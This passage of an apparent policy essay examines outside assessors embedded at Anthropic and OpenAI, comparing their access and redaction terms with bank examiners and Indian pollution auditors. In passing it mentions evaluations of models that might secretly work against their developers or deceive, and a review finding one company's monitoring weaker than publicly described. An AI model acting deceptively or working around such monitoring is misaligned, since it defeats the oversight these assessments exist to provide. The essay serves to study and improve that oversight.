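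The law covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded reviewer who works on catastrophic risks clearly qualifies, but a champion might not, especially one who volunteered and whose contract mentions only research. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a champion who reported a suspected violation of the law, but many dangerous decisions are legal. A laboratory that wants its champions to have the stronger protection should write the safety role into their job descriptions.

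## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside organisations place staff in their offices to examine their models and safety practices. Either company can ask these assessors to leave, but it can't dismiss them the way OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety staff that October. The assessors are not second-line staff, because neither company employs them or relies on them to manage its risks. Their placement is a test of whether a reviewer can get close to the work without being an employee.

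Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that each leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The agreements that followed differ much more than the promises did.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore lets the non-profit METR see the information and publish conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

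Anthropic gives six METR staff internal access similar to an employee's, but withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic reasons that a leak about architecture could be damaging, since METR also works with other AI companies, and that these details rarely matter to a risk assessment. METR must keep the six separate from its other staff, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

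On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

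Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. That would make it closer to first-line help than to independent assessment. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but the possibility of being bought gives an assessor an unusual reason to stay on good terms with its client.

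The published terms for three of the teams are detailed enough to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, with set exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
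| Redaction | Categories agreed in advance, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to a colleague | Pre-approved employees, with limits on publishing what they say | No rule in the published terms |

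Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but if the two disagree about whether a passage falls into a category Anthropic may redact, Anthropic makes the final decision. METR can then publicly describe what access it received, so Anthropic cannot hide that a dispute took place.

Apollo's rule on conversations is stricter. For example, Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that a team skipped a safety test only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, such as from the test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But OpenAI may also learn what an engineer has told the assessors, which could make engineers more careful about what they say, particularly after a colleague who had worked with METR lost his job.

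### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI controls the assessors' access but not their conclusions. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model, read models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and run some of their own tests. If they want more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

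This is a good way to discourage unreasonable refusals, since OpenAI knows that readers will see them. It works less well for things the assessors don't know to request. An employee who has spent a year on the project might know that an abandoned test produced strange results, but an assessor who has never heard of the test cannot ask for them.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but a company could also use them to reject an assessor it expected to be difficult.

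If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, though it may also approach the committee directly. Few of the reviewers at Microsoft, JPMorgan or Boeing had such a clear route past the managers whose work they were checking.

The committee will also receive the unredacted report, which matters because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company can use an unreleased model to write code or help train its successor, so the model could already be dangerous without the public knowing. The committee would at least be able to act on that danger.

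Transluce says its access is "not comparable to" employee-like access. The two organisations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a step towards what Altman promised. But they have not settled the details, and OpenAI could decide after six weeks that it has shown enough.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

Two sets of reviews show what an outside assessor can learn from a company's private information, but neither is a clean test of Anthropic's October terms.

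*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of an August report. Anthropic engaged the reviewers before it announced the new access, and it kept the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15, 2026. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring system had responded. After reading them, the reviewers rated some risks higher, and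 the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

These findings are useful, but they came from reading a document. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, also relied on documents when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. A company that wants better outside review could therefore begin by sharing more documents. Embedding an assessor is worthwhile only if it uncovers things that nobody wrote down or that an assessor would not know to request.

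METR's next assessment involved much more contact. From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

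Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this too.

Private access helped METR with its central comparison by giving it scores for models that Anthropic had never released and the dates on which most employees could start using them. An outsider can plot progress only from public launches, which may come months later. Access also let METR compare a public statement with a private report, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave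 a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This concern suggests that METR had not simply adopted Anthropic's view.

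Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the set categories it announced in October. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back.

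Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because disclosing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger that METR was measuring. But it also gives the company a reason to withhold the strongest evidence when the findings matter most.

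Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check could have shown whether safety researchers were getting a reasonable share, which is hard to judge from a company's public statements.

### Friends, funders and permission to stay

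Some critics think METR could not restrain Anthropic even with perfect access. In mid-September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) answered the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no.

Gyges's main objection is to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that METR might fail a similar test. An assessor who socialises with a company's researchers may "go native", as Kaplan and Mikes feared embedded risk managers might, even before starting work inside the company.

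The criticism also applies to METR's work at OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community had always been small and people from the leading labs were well suited to evaluating models.

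The people who best understand how frontier models are trained have often worked at a company that trains them, and excluding them all would leave assessors who are easier to mislead. But METR could still keep people with close personal ties off the relevant team. In the acceleration study, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. This was sensible, but it relies on people to report their own conflicts.

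The objection about money is weaker. METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments, but it takes free access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of support. METR has also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits being unable to prove it. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR probably doesn't need any AI company's money to survive.

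METR needs the companies' permission to work inside them. Gyges argues that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. METR criticised the redactions even though it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies, and this counts in its favour. But an assessor can also soften a report in ways that nobody outside will notice, so a few critical reports can't rule out pressure to be lenient.

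In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the assessors too. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing friendly assessors. The acceleration study shows that this is only a partial solution, because Anthropic controlled the evidence that readers would need to judge METR.

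Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors in OpenAI's programme had a narrow scope and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. The assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list.

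OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had acted without the law requiring it, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

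The limits on conversation seem the most damaging. An assessor who has documents but can't talk freely with employees is much like a review board that works on site. The assessor may read more than an off-site board would, but will still miss the doubts that an engineer would mention over lunch.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work inside the company because it knows far more about its risks than they could learn from outside.

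Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. If they find serious problems, their agency can issue binding orders, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC did after JPMorgan's London trading losses. METR has a contract and the right to publish, which is a freedom US bank examiners lack because their reports are normally confidential. Publication may embarrass a company into making changes, but it doesn't let METR require them.

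Legal power does not prevent capture either. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and deferred too much to banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

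Beim's evidence came from interviews at a single institution that was trying to explain a failure, so it can't show how common capture was. But it shows that a public salary and the force of law are not always enough to prevent it. An examiner also needs the bank's cooperation to get information and a boss who will support an unpopular finding. METR's six assessors have the same needs, but they have the advantage that METR's managers have publicly staked its reputation on candour.

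In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied banks whose local supervisory office had closed, so staff farther away supervised them. Compared with similar banks in the same places and period, these banks paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. These findings are evidence against keeping supervisors at a distance, as one might conclude from Beim's report that they should be.

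Their study compares outcomes, so it is stronger evidence on the value of closeness than interviews about culture. It covers government offices near banks, not examiners working inside them, and the supervisors kept their legal powers throughout. Still, if capture had outweighed the benefits of local knowledge, the banks should have become safer when the supervisors moved away. JPMorgan's experience also suggests that closeness helps, since none of its government examiners worked in the office that made the disastrous trades.

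### How long should an assessor stay?

A regulator can rotate its inspectors to try to limit their friendships with the people they inspect while still letting them get to know the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, has long limited a posting at one plant to seven years. This gives inspectors time to learn how a complicated plant works, but they know from the start that they will leave.

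The AI pilots have the opposite problem. Suppose an assessor needs L weeks to learn a company's systems and stays for T weeks. The share of the stay left for informed assessment is

1 − L/T

If assessors need three weeks to learn how the company works, they have 50% of a six-week visit left for assessment, or 82% of a four-month visit of about 17 weeks. In a seven-year posting, three weeks is negligible, but assessors have much longer to make friends at the company. Transluce's staff are unlikely to lose their independence during six weeks at OpenAI, and are more likely to leave just as they begin to understand what they are seeing.

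AI companies change faster than nuclear plants, so seven years would probably be too long. A posting of a year or two might be a reasonable compromise, with departures staggered so that someone always knows the systems. This arrangement may require more assessors than the field can supply. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and six of them are already at Anthropic.

Rotation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest when an assessor hopes to work for the company next. US law bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Transluce's published terms contain no such cooling-off period. One would restrict assessors' job options considerably, because a few AI companies offer many of the best jobs in their field, and the organisations employing them might have to pay more to compensate. But without one, an assessor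 could negotiate a salary with a company a month after criticising its safety practices.

### Who chose and paid the pollution auditors

A field experiment in India offers the strongest evidence on how much an assessor's incentives matter. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

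*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for a random selection of about half of 473 factories. The other factories carried on as before. For the selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff later repeated some measurements as a check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

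Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest people.

The factories' pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Factories that could no longer rely on false reports had a reason to reduce their emissions. None of the evidence on champions, embedded ethicists or risk managers traces how a reviewer's independence affects the reviewer's incentives and, in turn, the harm itself.

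The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. It also tested auditors who visited factories, not people who worked there every day. And the auditors were reporting to a regulator that could punish violations, which METR and Transluce are not.

Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture is the AI arrangement that most resembles Gujarat's old system, because Anthropic chose the assessor and pays it directly. Anthropic has said the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither source exists yet. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes part of the problem, but they still depend on the companies they assess for access. A company that can decline to renew access has much the same power over an assessor as a factory that can hire a different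 auditor next year.

An AI version of the reform would have a government body or an independent fund assign qualified assessors to companies and guarantee their access for a fixed period. A second organisation could re-examine a sample of their work using the same private evidence. Such a check would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that assessors use inconsistent methods and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that a company would least like to share. Two competent, honest assessors could also reach different estimates of how much AI had accelerated research from the same evidence.

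Anthropic has set a target date of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. If governments provided only funding, the companies would still choose who assesses them and decide when the assessors have to leave.
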